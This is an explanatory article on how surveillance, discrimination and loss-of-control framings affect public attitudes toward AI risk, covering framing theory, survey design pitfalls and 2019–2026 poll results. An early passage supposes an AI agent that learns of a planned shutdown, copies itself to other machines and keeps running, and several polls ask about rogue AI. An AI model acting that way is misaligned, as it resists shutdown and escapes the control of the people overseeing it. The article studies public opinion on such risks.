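# Surveillance framings and loss-of-control framings in public attitudes toward AI risk

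## What are these framings, and how is their effect on opinion measured?

Surveillance framings and loss-of-control framings are two ways of explaining to the public why artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. A surveillance framing describes governments or companies using AI to watch, track or profile people. A loss-of-control framing describes AI systems that act against human intentions and that humans cannot correct. A third, the discrimination framing, describes systems that treat groups unfairly, for instance in policing, hiring or lending. It often appears alongside the surveillance framing because the same database can be used both to track people and to sort them unfairly.

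Pollsters, academics and campaign groups have studied how these framings affect what people worry about, which risks they put first and which laws they want. Few have compared surveillance directly with loss of control. More often they compare a group of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job loss, with existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. The present harms are labelled "immediate risks", and a finding about them as a group may not hold for each one.

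### Who does the harm, and what would stop it

A police force that runs facial recognition software over video of a protest and keeps a list of who came is carrying out state surveillance. An employer is carrying out corporate surveillance when its software logs every keystroke and scores staff on how busy they look. An example of discrimination is a bank's lending model that has learned from past decisions and turns down applicants from one neighbourhood more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. It would be a loss of control if an AI agent running a company's servers found a plan to shut it down, copied itself to machines elsewhere and kept running.

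| Framing | Who does the harm | Who suffers | When | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | Police, intelligence agencies, ruling parties | Protesters and minorities first, potentially any citizen | Now | Warrants, court oversight, bans on particular uses |
| Corporate surveillance | Employers, online platforms, data brokers | Workers and customers | Now | Privacy law, limits on collecting data |
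| Discrimination | Organisations that build or use a biased system, often without meaning to | Members of the disadvantaged group | Now | Audits, a right of appeal, equality law |
| Loss of control | The AI system itself | Potentially everyone | Mostly in the future | Safety tests before release, reliable shutdown, a pause or ban on the most capable systems |

The remedies for the two dangers hardly overlap. Requiring a warrant for facial recognition would do nothing about a system that resists shutdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Such a ban would not affect the use of cameras at protests. A person could support both laws, but it takes evidence to tell whether hearing about one danger makes people want the law against the other more or less.

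Some cases are hard to classify under either framing. Misuse means harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Read literally, that includes police surveillance, though the word more often calls to mind criminals and terrorists. A terrorist who used an AI model to design a pathogen could pose an existential risk, even though the model would be doing what its user wanted. A survey item about "AI causing a catastrophe" doesn't distinguish this from loss of control. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) partly distinguished the two by testing messages about weapons of mass destruction separately from messages about existential risk.

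AI-enabled authoritarian rule is harder to classify. A government that watched everyone so closely that nobody could ever remove it would be a surveillance harm on the largest scale, and its endless rule might also count as permanent collapse. But citizens would have lost control to other people rather than to the AI, which would be working as the government intended.

In discussions of autonomous weapons, "human control" means that a soldier or commander decides whether to fire. Someone can insist on that because they want a person to be accountable for each death, without having considered whether an AI system might escape its operators. A poll in which most people demand human control over weapons is therefore weak evidence that they worry about rogue AI.

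### What a message changes

The usual theory here is emphasis framing, as the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman set it out in 2007. They treat an attitude as a weighted sum,

$$A = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is how good or bad a person thinks something is on consideration $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that consideration counts when she makes up her mind. An emphasis frame works on the weights.

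In an example with invented numbers, a voter thinks a law restricting police facial recognition is good for privacy (+6) and bad for catching criminals (−4). If she gives privacy a weight of 0.3 and crime 0.7, her attitude is (0.3 × 6) − (0.7 × 4) = −1, mildly against the law. After she reads an article about the protest list, she gives privacy 0.6 and crime 0.4, and her attitude becomes (0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 4) = +2. Her beliefs about what the law would do are the same, but the article has made her think more about privacy and less about crime.

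For a message to make a person give a consideration more weight, she must already have the consideration in memory, the message must bring it to mind, and, if she is thinking carefully, she must find it relevant. Surveillance probably meets these conditions for most adults. Loss of control may not, because a person who has never considered that an AI system could resist correction has no existing worry to give more weight to. A message about it must first teach her something, which is more persuasion or learning than framing in the strict sense.

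The difference shows up in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 survey of people at a Harvard talk and discussion. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, which is a change of belief. Researchers often use "framing effect" for both kinds of change, and they usually cannot say which one they have produced unless they measure the belief as well as the opinion.

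### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A report that "the public fears AI" could rest on any of four measurements: how worried people say they are (concern), how likely they think a harm is (perceived likelihood), where they rank that harm against others (priority), or whether they favour a particular rule (policy support).

Survey answers about concern, likelihood, priority and regulation can point in different directions. Trippenbach and colleagues collected polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about loss-of-control scenarios, while other surveys found that both experts and the public thought catastrophic outcomes unlikely. People also ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but broadly favoured strong regulation. These findings are compatible, because an unlikely disaster can still be worrying if it is bad enough, and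 respondents can support regulation in a survey without giving anything up.

Ranking AI against problems such as war and unemployment measures its salience, meaning how important people consider it relative to other issues. Priority among AI harms is narrower, since someone could rank loss of control first among the dangers of AI but rank AI twentieth among the country's problems.

In the Harvard survey, 96% of respondents agreed after the event that AI existential risk should be a global priority. They did not have to rank other issues below it, so their agreement is closer to an expression of strong concern than to a ranking. They had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so the figure does not show what the general public thinks.

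Public opinion research on AI measures judgments more often than feelings. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) used a database of about 1,800 survey questions and found that 88% of those from public opinion studies were about knowledge, beliefs and evaluations, 7% about behaviour and 4% about emotional responses. Much of what newspapers describe as fear of AI is probably a judgment that AI is risky, which people can hold calmly.

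### Competition, independence and reinforcement

Two accounts of harm can be related in three ways, which can be defined so that an experiment could distinguish them. In a hypothetical experiment, one randomly assigned group reads a message about loss of control and another reads nothing. Both groups then rate their concern about surveillance from 0 to 10, and the group that read nothing averages 6.0.

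- Competition: the group that read about loss of control averages clearly less, say 5.4.
- Reinforcement: it averages clearly more, say 6.5. Higher support for rules against surveillance would count too.
- Independence: the averages are so close, and measured so precisely, that any remaining difference is too small to matter.

Independence is the hardest of these relations to establish, because finding no significant effect is not enough to show it. Suppose each group has 500 people and about 60% are concerned. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then roughly 6 percentage points either way. An observed drop of 2 points is compatible with anything from a real drop of 8 to a real rise of 4, so it rules out none of the three relations. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. Researchers who want to claim independence should decide in advance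 the smallest shift they would care about, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero.

Reading about loss of control might raise concern about surveillance even if reading about surveillance has no effect on concern about loss of control, so a full test needs both messages. A correlation between the two concerns would not show that one raises the other, because people who worry about both police cameras and rogue AI may simply distrust new technology.

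The answer can also depend on which outcome is measured. Suppose the message raises concern about surveillance from 6.0 to 6.3 and concern about loss of control from 5.0 to 7.0. Both ratings rise, which counts as reinforcement. But if the same people are asked which harm the government should deal with first, loss of control may well overtake surveillance. A researcher who used only one of these questions would miss part of the message's effect.

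The best-known claim that AI risk framings compete is the distraction hypothesis, the idea that talk of existential risk from AI reduces concern about its immediate risks. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, presents such talk as a way for companies to avoid regulation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

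### How the main methods work

A randomised experiment measures a message's effect by letting chance decide who sees it. Suppose a computer randomly sends 500 of 1,000 respondents to an article on facial recognition and the other 500 straight to the questions. If 62% of the readers and 54% of the others support a licensing law, the article raised support by about 8 points, give or take sampling error, because the two groups differed only by chance before one read it. Both groups should take the same survey because, as the British polling company YouGov points out, events in the news could affect the comparison if separate surveys were run at different times.

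The experiment cannot show which part of the article changed people's opinions. If an article about surveillance is also frightening, the fear may explain the result. The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. A loss-of-control article might raise support for regulation by 5 points compared with no article, but by nothing compared with a surveillance article. Having people read an article once on a screen also doesn't show whether the effect lasts a week or persists after they hear an opponent's reply.

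An experiment still has to end with a question, and the format of that question strongly affects what the researcher can find. Suppose 100 people all privately rate their worry about surveillance at 8 out of 10 and their worry about loss of control at 7.

On a rating scale, the averages are 8 and 7, so both harms worry people a lot. Both ratings can rise together, which makes this a good format for detecting reinforcement. Its weakness is that respondents can rate every harm highly without having to choose between them, so ratings for a long list of harms tend to cluster near the top.

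A forced choice makes people pick. Ask the same 100 which harm worries them more and surveillance wins 100 to 0. The result is accurate, and it would support a headline that nobody worries most about AI escaping control, even though everybody in the sample worries about it quite seriously. Because the shares have to add up to 100, one option can only gain what another loses. Such a question can show priorities, but it will produce something that looks like competition whatever people feel. (Pollsters also use the term differently. In a comparison by Pew Research Center, "forced choice" meant answering each item on a list separately instead of ticking all that apply. Estimates from that format ran 8 points higher on average, and nobody had to trade one item off against another.)

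The answer options also affect poll results. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that after the 2008 US presidential election, 58% of voters chose the economy from a list when asked which issue had decided their vote, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. In 2002, 52% thought it more important for President Bush to focus on domestic policy and 34% on foreign policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced foreign policy as the second option, 52% chose it and 33% chose domestic policy. A poll that sets "police tracking you with cameras" against "long-term risks from advanced AI" could similarly favor the first option, because it is a vivid example rather than a broad category.

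MaxDiff, also called best-worst scaling, extends the forced choice to long lists. Respondents repeatedly see a few items and pick the most and least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions with 4 random messages in each, so they saw each message a little over three times on average. Picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible pairings, so a few questions yield many comparisons. A simple score subtracts a message's worst picks from its best picks and divides the result by the number of times it appeared. For example, a hypothetical message that appeared 400 times, with 160 best picks and 60 worst picks, would score +0.25.

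The score is relative. According to *Using best-worst scaling to inform policy decisions in Africa*, a literature review, participants have to prioritise even if they like all the options, so something must come last. It is also easy to read too much into the distances between scores. Quirk's, a market research trade publication, described a simulation in which 300 artificial respondents always picked the highest number as best and the lowest as worst. One version used the numbers 1 to 10, and the other replaced 10 with 100. The method could not detect the change, because 100 beats 9 exactly as often as 10 does.

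This limits what follows from Trippenbach and colleagues' comparison of which messages would make people most likely to act. Existential risk scored lowest of six themes, behind children, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that existential risk messages fail to mobilise people, but the MaxDiff scores alone cannot support that. There was no control group without a message, and a theme can come last while still moving people somewhat. The study also had no surveillance theme, and its inequality theme only roughly matches discrimination.

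In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. For example, each of two AI bills might include or omit a ban on live facial recognition, a compulsory bias audit and a shutdown requirement, and have a high or low cost. If people choose bills with the facial recognition ban 56% of the time and bills without it 44% of the time, the ban adds 12 points, averaged over everything else in the bills. If the shutdown requirement adds 20 points, it increases support more than the ban does. This is probably the best of these methods for finding out what people would give up. It does not show that a majority wants either bill, because respondents who dislike both must still choose one, and it does not reveal why they like a feature. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, warns that decisions about the task can influence results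 enormously. Asking which bill someone would vote for may well give a different winner from asking which would make them safer.

### Why agreement runs high, and why the sponsor matters

Many AI polls ask people whether they agree with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree regardless of what the statement says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* puts their share at roughly 10%. Pew Research Center reports that the tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed people, and when an interviewer is present. The bias can therefore distort comparisons between groups as well as the overall level of agreement.

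YouGov measured the effect of agree/disagree wording in a question on Ukraine. When respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the British government was not doing enough to help, 24% agreed. When the choices were too little, too much and about the right amount, 17% said too little. Some of that gap may come from the added middle option, but it gives a fair idea of the size of the effect.

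One-sided wording distorts answers more. In another YouGov experiment, 38% agreed with a statement that Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights to control its borders more firmly. When offered a plain choice between withdrawing and staying, 20% chose to withdraw. The 18-point gap reflects both the loaded reason and the agree-disagree format, though the Ukraine figures suggest that the reason accounts for most of it. YouGov chose the Convention because few people have firm views on it. The same is arguably true of AI, so many people would probably agree with a statement like "AI needs strict limits so that it never escapes human control" without holding that view firmly. Asking every respondent a question that includes a reason is in effect a framing treatment with no control group.

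One partial remedy for acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, is to give half the sample the reverse statement. Suppose 70% of one half agree that AI will probably escape human control, and 50% of the other half agree that it will probably stay under control. These figures total more than 100%, so they can't both be accurate. If the bias raises agreement equally in both versions, and everyone who does not agree disagrees, the best estimate of the share who expect AI to escape control is midway between the 70% who agreed with the first statement and the 50% who rejected the reverse. That gives 60%, with acquiescence adding 10 points to agreement in each version.

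Even well-worded questions can give misleading results if the sample is poor. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* found that an apparent effect from earlier research on acquiescence disappeared in a larger and better survey panel, and attributed the effect to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Dreksler and colleagues found that 43% of the AI opinion studies they could classify had recruited online samples without quotas or adjustments, and only 18% had used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Only 11% of the questions in their database offered a "don't know" option. On a subject as unfamiliar as loss of control, some of the recorded opinions are surely guesses. Polls are also hard to compare because a change of terminology or time horizon can change the answers a great deal, as Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) observe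 in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.

Question order can also act as a frame. In December 2008, Pew Research Center found that 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. A poll that asks about extinction and then about facial recognition may also influence answers through question order, unless the pollster randomises it.

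Whoever designs and pays for the survey makes all of these choices. Civil liberties groups, AI safety organisations and AI companies each have answers they would like to get, and they can get closer to those answers without inventing anything, by choosing which harms to list, which reason to include in the question and which results to publish. Dreksler and colleagues take their evidence on funding from medicine, where industry funding is associated with conclusions more favourable to industry, so the size of the effect in AI polling is unknown. Trippenbach and colleagues are open about their purpose, which is to mobilise the public. Their MaxDiff also shows how much a single sentence can affect the results. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which scored about zero without it.

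## Which AI harms worry people most?

Job loss usually comes at or near the top of Americans' concerns about the harms of AI, and surveillance tends to rank above loss of control. How worried people seem to be about loss of control depends heavily on the question. In autumn 2026, a minority appeared worried about it in some polls and a majority in others, and one poll produced both results.

### An early ranking with surveillance on top

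In January 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey of 2,000 American adults about 13 "governance challenges" that AI might create. Each person rated five of the challenges for how likely each was to affect large numbers of people in the United States and how important each issue was. In Appendix C of their report, Zhang and Dafoe multiplied average likelihood by average importance to get a combined score. Seven of the 13 are below.

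| Challenge | Likelihood | Importance | Combined score | Rank out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 | 1.77 | 1 |
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Technological unemployment | 62% | 2.50 | 1.56 | 6 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 | 1.54 | 7 |
| Hiring bias | 60% | 2.54 | 1.52 | 8 (tied) |
| Criminal justice bias | 56% | 2.53 | 1.41 | 12 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 2.47 | 1.36 | 13 |

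Value alignment, which is about whether AI systems act in line with what people want, is the closest item on the list to loss of control, though not an exact match. Critical systems failure is a looser match, since a system can fail disastrously without resisting correction.

The importance scores barely differ. Respondents gave value alignment 2.55 and surveillance 2.56, but they thought surveillance was more likely. If they had considered critical systems failure as likely as surveillance, its combined score would have been 0.69 × 2.47 = 1.70, moving it from last place to fifth. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about effects on people around the world. Surveillance still came first, but value alignment moved up to fifth.

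### Job loss now leads most lists

Job loss was the most common worry in the biggest recent survey, the first wave of the Anthropic Public Record. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64% of them, cognitive dependency (relying on AI until they can't think for themselves) worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries, though each worried fewer than half. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, which took the figure from Anthropic's chart.

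Anthropic, which sponsored the survey, makes the Claude models and has a stake in what the public fears. It's hard to say which way that would skew the results. Anthropic would presumably like people to be relaxed about AI because it sells it, but it also argues for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models, and more public fear of rogue AI would help that argument. YouGov did the fieldwork, and the sample is large enough that the sampling error is only 0.6 points either way. Anthropic's decision to count everyone from "somewhat worried" upwards as worried matters more, because a stricter cut-off could change the order of the harms as well as the percentages.

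People also bring up jobs when they aren't given a list to choose from. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* asked respondents to describe in their own words how AI would change things over the next five years, and job loss and economic displacement were by far the most common answers.

The top worry can change with the list of harms people are asked about. In October 2026 ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate possible consequences of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% of greater economic inequality and 33% of human extinction. The poll surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, according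 to KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). ABC News gave no figure for surveillance, so the results don't show whether people consider it a bigger risk than extinction.

The list of options had an even bigger effect in a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Asked for their greatest concern as AI improves, 29% of respondents chose higher electricity costs, 24% electricity blackouts and 21% job loss. Jobs came third here, although they were the top worry on the list given to Anthropic's respondents. The Politico list had two options about electricity, so people who worry about data centres had two ways to say so. The result may still be right, but it isn't good evidence that electricity has replaced jobs as the main public worry about AI.

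People often expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without worrying about losing their own. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in March 2026 that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in mid-2025. Half of Californians expected AI to worsen the job market in their part of the state within three years, while about three in ten workers were concerned about being replaced themselves.

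### Dependency is a different worry from rogue AI

The fear that people will stop thinking for themselves is widespread. In a May 2026 survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 55% of American adults were not confident that others would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were. About 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks.

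People could fairly describe fear of dependency on AI as a fear of losing control, so it is easy to confuse with the loss-of-control framing. A student who can no longer write an essay without a chatbot has lost some control over her own life, but the chatbot has done only what she asked, and a reliable way to shut it down would not help her. ABC's 62% figure is about dependency, not AI that defies people, although a headline could cite it to say that six in ten Americans fear losing control to AI.

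Dependency also complicates Anthropic's explanation of its ranking. Anthropic notes that the most common worries tend to be near-term and concrete and to have precedents in older technology, as dependency does with smartphones. But few of its respondents seem to be dependent on AI yet. Only about a fifth of those worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. People evidently can worry about something that hasn't happened to them, as long as they can picture it. Having seen other people constantly on their phones probably helps them picture dependency, while rogue AI has no everyday equivalent.

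### Surveillance ranks higher when the question says "privacy"

Privacy ranks higher as a concern in other polls than surveillance did in Anthropic's. In the California survey, 72% named privacy intrusion as one of the AI risks that concerned them most, more than for any other risk covered. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped (Balara, 2026). For job creation, the figures were 56% and 21%. Voters therefore rated AI's effect on privacy worse than its effect on job creation, whereas in Anthropic's survey job loss was a much more common worry than surveillance.

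I suspect the word "privacy" accounts for much of this, but the questions also differ. Fox asked voters what AI does to privacy, while Anthropic asked people what worried them. "Privacy" also covers far more than surveillance, including data leaks, chatbot companies keeping intimate conversations, and advertisers guessing that someone is pregnant. Only some of these involve anyone deliberately watching. The California answers reflect this wider meaning. There, 65% of respondents disagreed that they could control what personal information about them AI systems used or shared, and 59% did not trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protected their data. These complaints are about companies, so they fit the corporate version of the surveillance framing much better than the state version.

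State surveillance may worry people less when a poll question includes a purpose for it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45% supported the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes and 44% opposed it. The same people might well have said that surveillance worried them if the question had not included that purpose.

### Why loss of control looks small in lists and large on its own

In September and October 2026, several pollsters asked about AI acting against people, or something close to it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked whether future AI systems could threaten human survival and made respondents choose whether AI agents or human users were the greater concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covered worry about AI models acting on their own. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated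 Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. The table compares these pollsters' findings with those from Anthropic and ABC.

| Poll | Subject of the question | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Rogue AI destroying civilisation | Flag and rate it in a list of 20 harms | 27% at least somewhat worried |
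| ABC News, October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | Rate the risk, along with several others | 33% "high risk" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Autonomous AI agents harming humanity | Choose between this and humans using AI to harm humanity | 33% chose AI agents, 52% humans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | Say how concerned they were | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
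| CBS News, September 2026 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Say whether they worried about it | Most worried |
| Labow, September 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | Rate its importance as a government priority | About 80% extremely or very important |

Quinnipiac's two results are compatible. In total, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, and 52% chose human users over AI agents as the greater concern. Even if all of the remaining 48% were concerned about survival, at least 25% of adults must have shared that concern while worrying more about what people would do with AI. The real share is probably higher, because some of the 48% were surely unconcerned about survival.

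The survival question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten humanity, so it covers deliberate misuse as well as rogue AI, and only part of the 73% is concern about loss of control. Even the 52% is little evidence of concern about surveillance, because "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" more readily suggests weapons than surveillance, and Quinnipiac did not ask people to compare surveillance with anything else.

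Mild concern accounts for much of the gap between 73% and the lower figures. Only 38% were "very concerned" about human survival, and another 35% were "somewhat concerned". The 38% is close to the 33% who told ABC that the risk of extinction was high. A reasonable reading is that around a third of Americans are strongly worried about an AI catastrophe, and about as many again will say they are somewhat concerned if asked.

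Anthropic's 27% is harder to explain, because it includes people who were only somewhat worried. The survey took place almost a year earlier, which may explain some of the gap. Its scenario was also extreme. A person can worry that an AI agent will empty her bank account against instructions without expecting the end of civilisation. CBS's phrase "act on their own to harm people" would cover that worry, but Anthropic's wording would not. Finally, Anthropic asked people to flag harms that concerned them personally, and someone who considers rogue AI a serious problem for the world may not feel that it concerns her.

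Format can't fully explain extinction's low ranking, though. ABC's respondents could rate every risk high without trading one off against another, and they still rated extinction the lowest of the five risks that ABC News reported, below hacking and job loss. This resembles the pattern in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, where the gaps in likelihood were much bigger than the gaps in importance. A low ranking therefore doesn't mean that people think extinction would matter less than unemployment.

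The AP-NORC result is the easiest to misread because respondents were rating government priorities, and, as with autonomous weapons, they could want human control without fearing rogue AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carried the Associated Press report, protecting workers rated about as highly as human control. Only around half of adults gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Human control seems to have unusually wide support, but it is less clear what people mean by it.

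Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his number one concern was jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity, and said that people relate to it. In a ranking of concerns, Theusch would be counted under job loss, but he might well have said he was concerned about rogue AI too if asked about it.

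### Did concern about loss of control rise during 2026?

Concern may have risen, but the polls can't show whether it did. None of the questions in the table has an earlier result from 2026 for comparison. Quinnipiac, for instance, reported on human survival in September but not in March. Almost any difference between the Anthropic and Quinnipiac surveys, from the length of the list to the wording of the threat, could explain some of the apparent rise from Anthropic's 27% in late 2025 to Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026.

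The questions pollsters have repeated are mostly about general harm and jobs. Quinnipiac asked three times whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share choosing harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, then was 53% in September. The March poll's margin of error was about 3 points, so the last two figures are indistinguishable. Any change in public opinion over the summer didn't show up in answers to this question. The question might miss some changes, since a person can come to fear extinction and still find AI useful for writing emails.

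Worry about jobs has grown. In Gallup's polling, 79% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew Research Center also found an increase in every age group between 2024 and June 2026, from 61% to 73% among adults under 30 and from 58% to 63% among those 65 and over. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of people who said they were angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

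On the best available comparison, concern about existential risk has risen since 2023. In a YouGov poll that spring, cited by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race (18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned). Quinnipiac's equivalent figure in September 2026 was 73% (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Answers about likelihood moved in the same direction. In 2023, 17% told YouGov that AI was very likely to cause human extinction, and in October 2026, 33% told ABC that the risk was high.

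In both pairs, the share of people giving the strongest answer roughly doubles, so I'm fairly confident that concern has grown since 2023. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the increase, because more people will admit to concern about the milder phrase "could potentially threaten human survival" than about "might end the human race". Quinnipiac also interviews people by telephone, which tends to raise agreement.

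In September 2026, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Quinnipiac introduced its poll results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. This news may well have raised concern, but it also gave pollsters a reason to ask about rogue AI, so the run of alarming results that month may partly reflect a run of new questions. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described another September poll, by Politico, as showing that most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. The "Now" in that title implies a change, which a single poll cannot show. To measure one, Quinnipiac would need to ask its survival question again in the same words.

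### Where AI stands among other problems

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also rated 15 global risks, and "harmful consequences of AI" came near the bottom. They gave it an average likelihood of 45%, tied for lowest with synthetic biology, compared with 68% for cyber attacks and 69% for natural disasters. Only climate change got a lower score for impact.

That 45% is oddly low compared with the survey's other results. Respondents thought AI surveillance 69% likely to affect large numbers of people, and rated even the least likely of the 13 specific challenges at about 55%. Surveillance by AI is a harmful consequence of AI, so the general category should be at least as likely as any one example. The two questions set different thresholds for harm, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that people underestimate a broad category until someone tells them what is in it. If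 so, AI will look less pressing in a list of national problems than its individual harms do in a list of AI problems.

Rethink Priorities found a similar contrast in an April 2023 survey of 2,444 American adults. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI, 42% chose nuclear war and 8% chose a pandemic. In the YouGov poll, taken within weeks of this survey, 46% were concerned that AI might end the human race. Yet 72% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said they worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities suggests that YouGov's question may have mixed up how likely people thought extinction was, how bad it would be and how anxious they felt.

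In Rethink Priorities' data, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it in everyday life. That link was stronger than the one between worry and believing that AI could cause extinction within 50 years. Rethink Priorities suggests that this is because job loss and similar harms are easier to imagine, and people may feel they have some ability to prepare for them. Another possible explanation is that "more harm than good" covers every complaint about AI at once, so it predicts worry better than any single fear would.

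These figures are too old to show where AI ranked among political issues at the end of 2026. AI still ranked low in the later polls that Trippenbach and colleagues collected, but those polls predate the warnings of September 2026. In August 2026, half of Americans told Rutgers that they were worried about AI, whereas 28% had told Rethink Priorities that they worried about it a fair amount or more in daily life. The gap may not reflect a big change in opinion, because it takes much less concern to describe yourself as worried than to worry in daily life. Neither pollster asked people to weigh AI against inflation or healthcare.

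AI has become a campaign issue partly through data centres. The Associated Press reported that they had become prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, and about two-thirds of ABC's respondents opposed building new ones. Support seems to depend heavily on cost. In the Politico poll, 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it would add $50. A voter who ranks AI highly as an issue may be thinking about her electricity bill, so pollsters would have to ask her reasons to learn whether they include surveillance or rogue AI.

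## Do warnings about surveillance and discrimination raise support for limits on AI?

Warnings about government surveillance make people less willing to accept it, at least during the survey. In experiments in China, the drop was small for street cameras and larger for phone tracking. There is much less evidence that such warnings make people want legal limits, because most researchers asked whether people accepted a surveillance tool, not whether they wanted to restrict it. Warnings about discrimination have changed what people know about biased AI, but no experiment covered here shows that they raise support for bans or audits.

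### Telling people what the state wants the data for

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran the same experiment on two samples of Chinese internet users in March and April 2023, with 1,049 people in one and 1,084 in the other. Everyone read a paragraph on the benefits of digital surveillance: cameras make it hard for criminals to hide, and "health codes", which tracked people's exposure to Covid-19, had helped to contain the pandemic. The control group read nothing more. The other groups also read about one or both of two government aims:

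- Mass monitoring: the state uses cameras and phones to collect and analyse citizens' daily activities.
- Targeted repression: the state uses the same tools against dissent. The text said that health codes had kept people from travelling to withdraw their money from banks, and that cameras had monitored property owners who organised to defend their rights.

Chen and Zhan based these texts on cases that Chinese state media had reported. Respondents then rated four surveillance tools from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The table combines the two samples and shows how much each warning lowered support compared with the control group.

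| Tool | Average support | Monitoring warning | Repression warning | Both warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Phone location tracking | about 2.7 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Monitoring of phone use | about 2.2 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.22 |

All of these drops are statistically significant except the smallest, 0.05. A drop of 0.27 is equivalent to 27 in every 100 people moving one step down the scale, for instance from "support" to "oppose", while the rest stay where they were. That is a sizeable effect for a few sentences. The drop for cameras in public places is equivalent to 12 in every 100 people moving one step.

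Support depended far more on the surveillance tool than on the warning. Average support was 1.15 points lower for monitoring phone use than for public cameras, about four times the largest effect of any message. The warnings don't seem to have turned average support into opposition for any tool. People who read both warnings still rated location tracking at roughly 2.6, above the scale's midpoint of 2.5, and monitoring of phone use was below the midpoint even in the control group. Chen and Zhan's term "resistance threshold" describes the gap between cameras and phones better than it describes the effects of the messages.

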